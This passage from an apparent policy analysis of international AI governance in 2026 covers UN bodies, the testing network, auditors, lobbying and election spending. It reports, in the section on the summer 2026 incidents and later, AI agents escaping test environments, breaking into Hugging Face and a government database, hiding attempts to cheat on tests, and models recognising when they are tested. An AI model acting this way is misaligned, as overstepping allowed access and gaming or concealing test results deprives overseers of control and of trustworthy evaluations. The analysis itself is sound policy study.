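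The Global Dialogue first met a few days later, in Geneva. Its mandate is to hold a meeting of up to two days each year, where governments and others discuss AI and hear the panel's report. The Partnership on AI organised some of its work around the event. Finlay co-led the session on safe and trustworthy AI, and the Partnership used the meeting to announce an annual report and a public record of what organisations are doing to make AI responsible. Some of its partners are helping to pay for this work. The Partnership's involvement may be the start of a constituency for keeping the meeting going, though not for turning it into a negotiation, which might leave less room for non-profits.

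The resolution already leaves some room for broader mandates. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue are to hold talks between governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These talks will feed into a review during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when members may also decide whether and how the panel and the Dialogue continue. If either body's mandate grows then, it will be at a review that its founders scheduled two years in advance.

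### A Chinese initiative and a European regulator

China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has the shortest record. The initiative came from the Chinese government. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025, and it opened a year later. Its mandate has had no time to change, and the training places that Xi Jinping promised have hardly had time to create supporters.

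The European Union's AI Office is different because its powers are based in law. The European Commission set it up within its own staff in early 2024, and the EU's AI Act, passed that year, gave it the job of supervising general-purpose AI models. The Commission can fine companies that break the Act's rules for these models.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would widen this role. If a company built a model and also sold a chatbot that ran on it, the AI Office would become the only authority supervising the chatbot under the AI Act. National authorities had previously had a part in that supervision. The office would also supervise AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Parliament and national governments amended the package before it became law in July 2026, so the proposal is better evidence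 of who wanted the office to have a wider role than of how much wider its role became.

This is probably the only time governments have widened the mandate of any of these bodies, and the institution that would gain the power asked for it, as Barnett and Finnemore would expect. Companies had reason to like the change too, because one supervisor is easier to deal with than 27, and the same package postponed some of the AI Act's other duties. The Commission's own interest is hard to separate from the companies' influence, since it had been hearing their complaints about complexity when it wrote the proposal. The Commission made its request eight months before the incidents of summer 2026 and did not ask for more power in Europe after them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

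### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some had hidden their attempts to cheat on the tests, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics.

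The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI chose the Hugging Face breach as the subject of its first thematic brief, released on 21 September. Researchers had long thought that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that let it do so. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that all three conditions have now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and it accepted that neglect of basic cybersecurity explained much of what had happened.

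The brief was within the panel's existing mandate, so it does not show that the mandate widened. But the panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is the UN Security Council's responsibility. This gave governments a reason to deal internationally with a breach that a company could otherwise have described as a failure of its own test procedures.

Two days later, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that the Council should be involved because AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, warned at the meeting that such discussions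 "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that year's General Debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier. The incidents probably account for only part of that increase, because AI had also become far more capable and more widely used in those four years.

### Four calls for more

The main requests for new international arrangements all followed within about two months.

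| Date in 2026 | Who made the call | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | States to explore an institution for standards and verification |
| 13 October | About 400 scientists from 34 countries | A body to set containment standards and keep a register of security incidents |
| 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies, in Paris | Comparable tests, incident reporting and early warning |
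| 23 November | The UN secretary-general and the prime minister of Barbados | A common framework for managing AI risks within a year |

None of these calls changed the mandate of any body. They also differ in how much they would change if governments carried them out.

Finland and Norway led the September call. The text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has three requests:

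1. Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution for standards and verification.

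The last request is the most ambitious, but the word "explore" lets governments consider such an institution and decide against it. Twenty-two leaders signed at first, two of them from Finland. By late November, 32 states and the Commission supported the call, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, which cites the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill.

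The scientists were more specific about technology. They wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first and thought the register of incidents should eventually be public, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Bengio signed their letter too, although the UN panel he co-chairs can't prescribe policy.

### What the Paris signatories promised

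The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) contains more commitments than the other calls. Its signatories make three main promises.

- **Testing.** They will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the findings that aren't sensitive in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and results.
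- **Responsibility.** They will ensure that companies comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also install ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- **Warning.** They will share information about serious incidents and set up early warning systems. Governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns.

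The first governments to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. By the Bridgetown summit two weeks later, President Macron counted 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders.

The declaration names only one existing body, the testing network, as a place to do this work. The signatories "recognize the role" that the network can play in making methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions, which it was already trying to do. The declaration does not oblige the network to run the public repository, and the signatories could not have imposed that task on their own. Only four of the network's nine national members signed at first, and the United States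 was not one of the four.

The signatories were even more cautious about incident reporting. They saw value in classifying incidents the same way and strengthening existing reporting arrangements, but they agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism would help and what it might cover. National authorities remain responsible for standards and their enforcement. Macron later suggested that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles before entering a market, but the declaration contains no such condition.

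The declaration could still lead to wider mandates indirectly. If developers let independent evaluators examine their models, more evaluators will find work, and many will probably use the network's guidance. The Paris governments may thus be creating supporters for the testing network, just as Andean governments created the agencies that later became the Tribunal's main allies.

### A secretary-general with a month left

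UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the Bridgetown call in Barbados with the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley. He asked governments to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that need it to implement these measures, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*.

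Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* explains that the organisers wanted the framework to offer principles and methods that countries could adapt to their own systems, rather than be a treaty. Gill supported the case for outside help by noting that rich countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while the poorest have six.

These needs are real, and a ministry in a poor country could gain a lot from shared tests. But the Bridgetown call came mostly from the top of the UN, whose staff would have more to do if governments agreed to the framework. Guterres also proposed a fund to help countries develop their AI capacity, with initial pledges of around $3 billion. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, the hosts' closing statement names no donors, and there is no sign of commitments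 from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December. He plans to recommend that his successor pay particular attention to control of AI, but he can't do much more. Sterling Cole failed to win a larger role for the IAEA in 1958, even though he was in a stronger position than Guterres is.

Mottley's demands were closer to what a user might want. She thought an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and her government should be able to shut off the systems it buys. A buyer could put the second demand into a contract without any international body. But a small country has little bargaining power with a large developer, so it has good reason to want other countries to make the same demand.

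### A divided vote on the UN's own bodies

The day after the summit, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic development, approved by 79 votes to 57 a resolution that looked like a test of support for the UN's AI bodies. Russia drafted it, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. Its title, as reported in 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), refers to supporting the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

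Reports disagree about the number of abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, reports 47, but 72news.ru, citing the Russian news agency TASS, gives 42. EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions on a trade resolution that the committee approved at about the same time, so someone may have mixed up the figures for the two votes.

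Russia and its opponents described the dispute differently. In CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a Russian diplomat says that Western countries particularly disliked the passages on sharing technology and on preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI. EconoTimes reports mostly procedural objections. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft tried to influence the UN's separate review of digital policy before governments had properly discussed it. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural, and Britain said the text lacked consensus. The United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies. Both accounts may be accurate, since diplomats who dislike a text's substance often find it more polite to object to procedure.

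The vote is a poor measure of support for stronger international oversight. Norway and Canada voted against the draft, although both had signed the September call and the Paris Declaration. Mexico, which voted for the draft, asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue, which suggests it wanted more from the Dialogue than the draft offered.

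The UN's three decisions were also about different questions, so together they do not show that support for the panel had collapsed. Governments approved terms of reference in 2025, appointed members in February 2026 and judged a Russian text in November. The committee's approval was not final, because the full Assembly was due to consider the resolution in December.

### Did the calls come from users?

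The lists of signatories allow a rough check of whether taking part in the testing network makes governments want stronger international bodies. If it does, the network's members should have been more likely than other governments to sign the September call. EU countries are a useful middle group, because most of them take part only through the European Commission.

| Group of UN members | Countries | Signed at launch | Share |
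|---|---|---|---|
| National members of the testing network | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| Other EU countries | 26 | 8 | 31% |
| All others | 158 | 8 | 5% |

The pattern fits the constituency claim, but membership may not have caused it. Governments that already worried about AI were more likely both to set up a testing institute in 2024 and to sign a call for control in 2026. They also tend to be rich and to work together on other issues. The top group has only nine countries, so two more or fewer signatures would change its share a lot. The table also counts only governments, so it doesn't show whether evaluators or companies in those countries had asked their governments to sign.

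The two governments that led the call fit the claim poorly, because Norway does not belong to the network and Finland takes part only through the EU. The United States and South Korea are members, but neither was among the first signatories of the September call or the Paris Declaration, even though South Korea had hosted the network's meeting in July.

The text of the September call is better evidence of what prompted it. Its signatories mention AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, as well as warnings from scientists and executives. They don't mention any gap that the network or the panel had found in its own mandate. The panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach came out the same day, too late to have persuaded the leaders, who must have agreed on the text earlier. The panel's July report may have influenced some of them.

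The incidents therefore explain the timing of these calls much better than pressure from the bodies' users does. They don't fully explain the content, because most of what the leaders asked for had already been proposed before the summer, including an international agency, shared standards and independent testing. Companies had their own reasons for joining in. Nine signed in Paris, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked four months earlier.

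The existing bodies mattered mainly because states could build on them. The September call was for states to build on existing mechanisms, and the Paris signatories named the testing network so that they would not have to design a new one. This gives some support to the more modest argument for narrow bodies, that they already exist when a shock comes. But FATF issued new rules within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks, while no international AI body had gained any new powers nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face.

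## The groups for and against an international AI body

Heads of government, scientists and UN officials made most of the calls for international AI controls in 2026, in response to incidents. A constituency could still be forming among people whose income or work depends on how governments oversee AI. Such a group is relevant here if it would gain or lose from an international body and has said so publicly. It supports the constituency claim only if an international body helped create it or changed what it wants.

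### Evaluators and auditors

Third-party evaluators are the most likely supporters, because an international standard would give them something to check AI systems against. They are still small. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. But in August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Donors may spread the commitments over several years, so the real increase could be smaller. Vals AI, a company that measures how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year and announced a $40 million funding round. Larger firms such as Accenture are entering the same market.

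The new demand for outside evaluators comes from incidents, company pledges and American law. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to help explain what had happened. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that on 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, a voluntary document in which they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Testing is also getting harder. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described models that increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when someone is testing them.

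California gave AI auditors a legal role in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. One covers how independent organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A 2025 version of the registry bill would have let members of the public report misconduct by auditors, and the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost at $5 million to $10 million a year. Registered auditors will have an official credential that some competitors lack, and Pierson's theory of policy feedback predicts that people will defend a benefit like that.

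Auditors have already begun to ask for more rules. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House Accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what independence means, so a firm could help design a developer's controls and then issue a favourable report on them. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality reviews. The article acknowledges that Schellman sells accredited assessments of this kind. An auditor from another firm, A-LIGN, adds in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Both have a good point about quality, but the rules they want would also keep out cheaper rivals.

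Fathom, a policy nonprofit, has gone further and helped draft the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July. The act would have the federal government license "independent verification organisations" to test whether developers meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping" their work.

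All this lobbying targets Washington, the states or the companies themselves. Auditors might not want an international body to decide who is qualified. A firm on California's registry would gain if other countries accepted its reports, but it would lose if foreign auditors could then compete for its Californian clients. Firms with customers in many countries would probably disagree about this with firms that work in only one.

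The international testing network says in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that it wrote its first guidance to support evaluators. But the guidance covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. It also builds on a document from the American agency NIST, and for tests of agents it refers readers to several other sources, including a protocol from METR, which is itself an evaluator. An American evaluator could easily do without the network. METR lists its government partners as the British institute, the EU's AI Office, a NIST consortium and a Californian task force on cybersecurity, none of which is a global body.

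Funding is the one problem evaluators have that an international body might solve. Anthropic plans to embed staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its safeguards. It will pay for them itself, which creates a conflict of interest, though it says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR avoids this conflict by taking no payment for its risk assessments, but not every firm can rely on donations. An international fund could pay evaluators even when a developer disliked their reports. A national fund could do the same, and the licensing schemes that evaluators' allies have promoted so far are national or state ones.

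Evaluators' support would also be a questionable reason to widen a mandate. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. From the opposite political direction, *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation, a favourite project of people worried about extinction, has ended up helping AI companies.

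### National institutes and campaigners in Washington

National AI institutes would gain colleagues, shared methods and perhaps a stronger case for funding from their own governments. AISI, the British institute that coordinates the network, argues that good evaluation will need continued coordination between institutes, standards bodies and jurisdictions. This supports only the network's present work, but officials may not be able to say more in public, since civil servants normally argue for larger roles inside their own governments, out of public view.

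In the United States, people who want more testing mostly want it from national institutions, and advocates with limited time have plenty of domestic proposals to work on without turning to the UN. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a section on CAISI, the American testing body, and one on independent verification. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the American advocacy group ARI organised in September, asks President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a survey of American proposals from the same month, covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry schemes.

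### Developers and their employees

An international body could benefit developers by replacing many national requirements with one and by binding their rivals. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent positions reflect both motives. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the use of such evaluators. According to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, the two men and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the UN Security Council later that month for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

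Their more specific requests concern American law. In August, Anthropic supported both Californian bills on auditing. OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them, too late to have much effect on his decision. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments but that California could help establish the rules in the meantime. He had also told a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act that OpenAI supported the act's provision on verification organisations.

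Accascina, a former official at the UN Development Programme, makes the best case that developers would benefit from a global testing body. They already submit models to the British and American institutes, partly because the results are a credential. A multilateral body could offer one that the other 191 UN members would trust, and it could spare developers a separate deal with each country. He suggests starting with a small evaluation unit that uses the UN's existing computing centre and invites developers to extend their voluntary agreements to the unit.

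This argument is about what developers should want, and they haven't asked for international testing. How strong it is depends on what other governments do. If ministries in Brazil or Indonesia are willing to rely on British test results, a developer gains little from a third set of tests. If they start to demand their own tests, developers may prefer a single international one, much as airlines came to favor a global scheme once Europe threatened to charge them.

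Some companies would lose if an international body had power over the pace of AI development. The Brussels Times reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want development to continue at full speed. Nvidia has an obvious commercial reason, since it sells the chips developers use. Both companies signed the White House Accord, which calls for outside evaluators but sets no limit on speed.

Laboratory employees are a smaller group with disproportionate influence over their companies. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to a political network that opposes strict AI rules after massive pushback from the company's employees. Amodei wrote his September essay after researchers had left Anthropic and warned about AI's dangers. Employees can therefore change what a company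 asks of its government, a route to influence that neofunctionalists mostly overlooked.

Employees of AI companies also have something to gain from outside protection. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. An international body that offered employees a confidential channel might win their loyalty, and the governments that signed the Paris Declaration have promised national channels of this kind. But the employees' concerns came from their own work and from the incidents, and no international body had helped them when they spoke up.

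### Governments that want computing power and training

Poorer countries' governments would gain from a body that gave them computers, training and access to test results. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in July Secretary-General Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a network for exchanging expertise. The fund still has no named donors.

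These governments are members of the UN, so they can express a view there without lobbying anybody. The domestic constituency would be the university that received the computers or the ministry whose staff took the courses, and it can't exist until the money arrives. If it forms, it may resemble the nuclear research institutes that valued the IAEA for its equipment and had no particular interest in inspections.

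An older UN initiative also gives reason to doubt that the benefits will be large. In July the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, whose tasks include widening access to AI. The ITU modelled it on a broadband commission it set up with UNESCO in 2010. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, points out that after that commission's 15 years of advocacy, a quarter of the world's population still has no internet connection.

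### What Washington would give up

The American government already has much of the power that an international body might want. According to Accascina, the Commerce Department released Anthropic's most capable model to roughly a hundred American institutions, two weeks after export controls had taken it offline for everyone. The White House made both decisions. If a multilateral body had a say in such releases, the United States would have to share a power it can currently use alone.

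President Trump's objection to global governance also fits his preference for letting companies govern themselves at home. A White House official told Curi that "these people are not 12-year-olds", and that companies worried about their models have every right to slow them down. The official also complained that the leading companies had not agreed on what they wanted. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review one another's models, which would not require an international body.

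The administration supports some international cooperation on AI. In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative, according to Anews. They agreed to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. Six of the ten signatories, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, also belong to the testing network. Those governments now have a second forum in which the United States is keen to work with them, and they may not want to annoy it by enlarging the testing network.

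### The money in American elections

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with money from Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light federal regulation and opposes separate state rules. Public First, which formed a few months later to counter it, supports stricter regulation. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026), Anthropic has given millions more to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that it spend none of the money on elections.

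The available counts of their spending cover different periods and probably different kinds of spending.

| Count | Leading the Future | Public First and groups with similar aims |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional primaries (UA.News) | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
| General election, to 20 October (UA.News) | About $8 million | $6.9 million |
| Whole campaign (NDTV Profit) | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by Public First's own figures |

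The first two rows come from UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which summarises CNBC's analysis of federal filings. The article's figures are rough, since they add up to $73 million but it gives a total of about $78.5 million. The side asking for stricter rules spent slightly less than its opponents in the general election up to 20 October, but more in the primaries and apparently more overall. That is unusual for a dispute over regulating an industry, and it happened because part of the industry funded the side asking for stricter rules.

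The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to stop him, and groups on the other side spent about $15 million to help him. He lost 39% to 35%. After that, both networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance observers told him the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

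The election results don't show clearly which group won. Voters elected 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, with two races still undecided, and 10 of the 17 Public First backed. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. The group also spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. This was its largest expenditure of the general election, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds in Florida's election for governor, but he later supported state rules that its funders opposed.

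Neither network was fighting over an international body. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), the industry's committees aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. But an American president who wanted to join a strong international body would face the same organisations. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A treaty needs 67 if every senator votes, so its opponents would have to persuade only 34. If Goldstein and Martin's argument about precise rules applies here, those opponents would try harder once there was a specific text to defeat.

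Public opinion may limit what the money can achieve. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules. That question was about Congress, so the answers are better evidence of support for national law than for an international body.

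### Civil society groups that distrust the UN's partners

Some campaigners want international oversight of AI but object to who takes part in it. The AI for Good Global Commission has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but none from civil society or universities. Signatories of an open letter to the ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, complained that AI governance "cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives". Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, argues that organisations working with vulnerable people are the first to hear from those harmed by AI. Access Now, a digital rights group, announced a counter-summit called "Not AI for Good".

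These groups would probably accept a broader UN role if they had seats and companies had less influence. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because a testing body may need the cooperation of the same company executives who alienate campaigners. For now the commission can't make rules, so the campaigners have lost little by staying outside it.

The Future of Life Institute, which supports an international regime, also asks national governments to act first, through measures they could take without joining an international body. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed the speeches at the UN in September but said that every country should immediately license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt the most dangerous research and close its market to companies that fail basic safety requirements.

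### Does any group fit the claim?

No group described above both depends on an international AI body and has publicly lobbied its own government to widen that body's mandate, though four organisations come fairly close.

When Scale AI, an American company, became the first independent evaluator to work with the American testing institute, it said it looked forward to extending the opportunity to other members of the international network. It evidently expected the network to bring it customers. But it got that role through an agreement with its own government, and hoping for customers doesn't amount to asking for a more powerful network.

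The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group to which Hickok and colleagues belong, proposed an international panel on AI while a UN advisory body was still deciding what to recommend. The group says its proposal informed the advisory body's report, which helped lead to the panel and the Global Dialogue. It now wants the next secretary-general to build on them. The group supports both bodies, but its support for a panel began before the panel existed, and its latest appeal concerns the choice of a UN leader.

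In July, the Partnership on AI asked for the testing network to be strengthened. This is the closest match to a user asking for more, but the Partnership doesn't depend on the network, and meeting its request would not require giving the network stronger powers.

The most interesting candidate is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for comparing the performance of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many AI products run. The academy is leading an effort to turn that standard into a working system of tests, which Stokel-Walker says its backers describe as global public infrastructure. If the effort succeeds, the ITU will have moved from writing a standard into testing, driven mainly by a national institute. But the academy is an arm of the Chinese state, so an outsider can't tell whether it is pressing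 its government or carrying out government policy. Haas had the same problem with state-controlled unions at the ILO. One Western participant, the cybersecurity strategist Arnaud Taddei, said of his Chinese colleagues that "they have planned it".

Private lobbying could hide a better example, and a university in Kenya or a software company in Singapore might press its ministry for years without attracting attention abroad. The bodies are also very young, but a constituency doesn't always need years to start making demands. American auditors were writing articles calling for better rules less than six weeks after the White House Accord appeared. The accord promised auditors paying clients, and California's registry offers them a credential. The testing network offers public, voluntary guidance, which an evaluator who finds it useful can keep using even if the network never gains another power.

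## Whether an AI safety body would follow the same path

American refrigerant makers fought limits on CFCs in the early 1980s, but thirty years later they were asking governments to limit HFCs. So the weak constituency for an international AI body in 2026 doesn't tell us much about how strong it will be in 2040. A better guide is whether AI has the features that mattered when older mandates widened.

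| Condition | Ozone | Nuclear inspection | Money laundering | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can regulated firms profit from stricter rules? | Yes, by selling patented substitutes | Rarely | Rarely | A few might |
| Does the major principal support the body? | Mostly | Yes | Yes | It opposes global governance |
| Is the technology strategic? | Hardly | Extremely | Somewhat | Extremely |
| How many firms control it? | A few chemical companies | 6 to 59 makers of each controlled item | Thousands of banks | One to three at many steps of chip production |
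| How soon did groups form around the rules? | National offices within about five years | No inspections for five years | Main professional association after 12 years | Within weeks, but around national rules |

### Who could profit from strict rules

The biggest difference from the ozone case is that a limit on frontier AI would not bring developers new sales. A limit on HFCs moved customers to products that DuPont and Honeywell had patented, but nobody sells a safe substitute for frontier AI that does the same work. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of a book on AI governance, Chesterman (2026) observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals in practice. Companies would behave this way if they found uniform rules convenient and strict ones expensive.

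This could change if a company patented a chip that can prove how much computing it has done without revealing what the computing was for. An agreement that required such chips in every large data centre would be very profitable for that company, which would probably lobby hard for inspections. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes several related features, including chips that confirm their own location and chips that customers can't connect into large clusters. The closest counterpart to DuPont may therefore be a chip designer rather than an AI developer. But a designer that already sells chips worldwide would like the agreement less if it also banned sales to countries that hadn't joined.

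Inspections also put trade secrets at risk. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against adding a verification system to the treaty on biological weapons because they feared losing their trade secrets. AI developers have at least as much to fear, since a thief could carry a trained model out of the building on a small drive.

### Inspecting the most powerful members

The nuclear case shows that governments can agree to strong inspections of a strategic technology, but the superpowers supported those inspections largely because they applied to other countries. Hatz reports the view that the NPT became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. On the same view, the major powers won't reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what would make it stable.

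The location of inspections makes the problem worse. Nuclear inspectors work mainly in countries that have given up nuclear weapons, whereas AI inspectors would need to work largely in the United States and China. Kerry and colleagues note that both governments consider AI central to their security and competitiveness, and so expect the deepest cooperation to happen within alliances. The US government might eventually accept a body that mostly inspected other countries' data centres, but that body would struggle to explain why it was leaving the most capable developers alone.

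Inspectors would at least know where to start, because few companies are involved. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each item that nuclear suppliers have agreed to control, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Brundage, who favours an inspectorate, similarly points out in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that nine countries have nuclear weapons, but there is only one TSMC (the Taiwanese company that manufactures the most advanced chips) and only one ASML (the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing them).

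The same concentration lets a couple of governments block an agreement. A body would also have to recruit many of its experts from the few companies it oversees. The advantage for inspectors could disappear if developers learned to train powerful models on fewer chips, or on chips scattered across many sites. Belfield admits his proposals would then be much less attractive.

### How long mandates took to widen

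Three of the older bodies took very different lengths of time to gain a major new task or power.

| Body | Founded | First major widening | Years | Later widening | Years from founding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | 1987 | More chemicals and a fund, 1990 | 3 | HFCs, 2016 | 29 |
| IAEA | 1957 | All peaceful nuclear material in treaty members, 1971 | 14 | Wider access for inspectors, 1997 | 40 |
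| FATF | 1989 | Proceeds of other serious crimes, 1996 | 7 | Terrorist financing, 2001 | 12 |

The median time to the first major widening is seven years. Which changes count as major is a matter of judgement, and dating the IAEA's first from 1964, when its inspectors gained access to larger reactors, would halve its wait. The choice of cases is a more serious problem, because all three mandates eventually widened. Including cases like the test-ban treaty, which has waited thirty years to come into force, would make the typical wait longer.

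AI develops much faster than this. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites 2026 estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and that the quickest frontier data centre took about four months to build. Seven years is 12 times that lead and 21 times that construction time. If a body tested only American models because they were the most capable, Chinese models would reach the same level about seven months later, probably long before the members had agreed to include them. *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that Guterres gave governments a year to develop a framework, and even that is longer than the American lead.

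Constituencies form quickly around AI rules, as American auditors showed in the weeks after the White House Accord, but rapid changes in AI can also break them up. An evaluator that has built its business on one set of tests will either press for new tests or find other work if the next generation of models makes the old ones useless.

Governments are usually the source of delay, and shocks have done the most to speed them up. Chesterman goes further and argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, as the League of Nations and the United Nations required world wars. He cites the ozone treaty as proof that swift action is sometimes possible, but its members were responding to an alarming hole in the ozone layer, and they soon had companies with substitutes to sell.

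### What four kinds of body could expect

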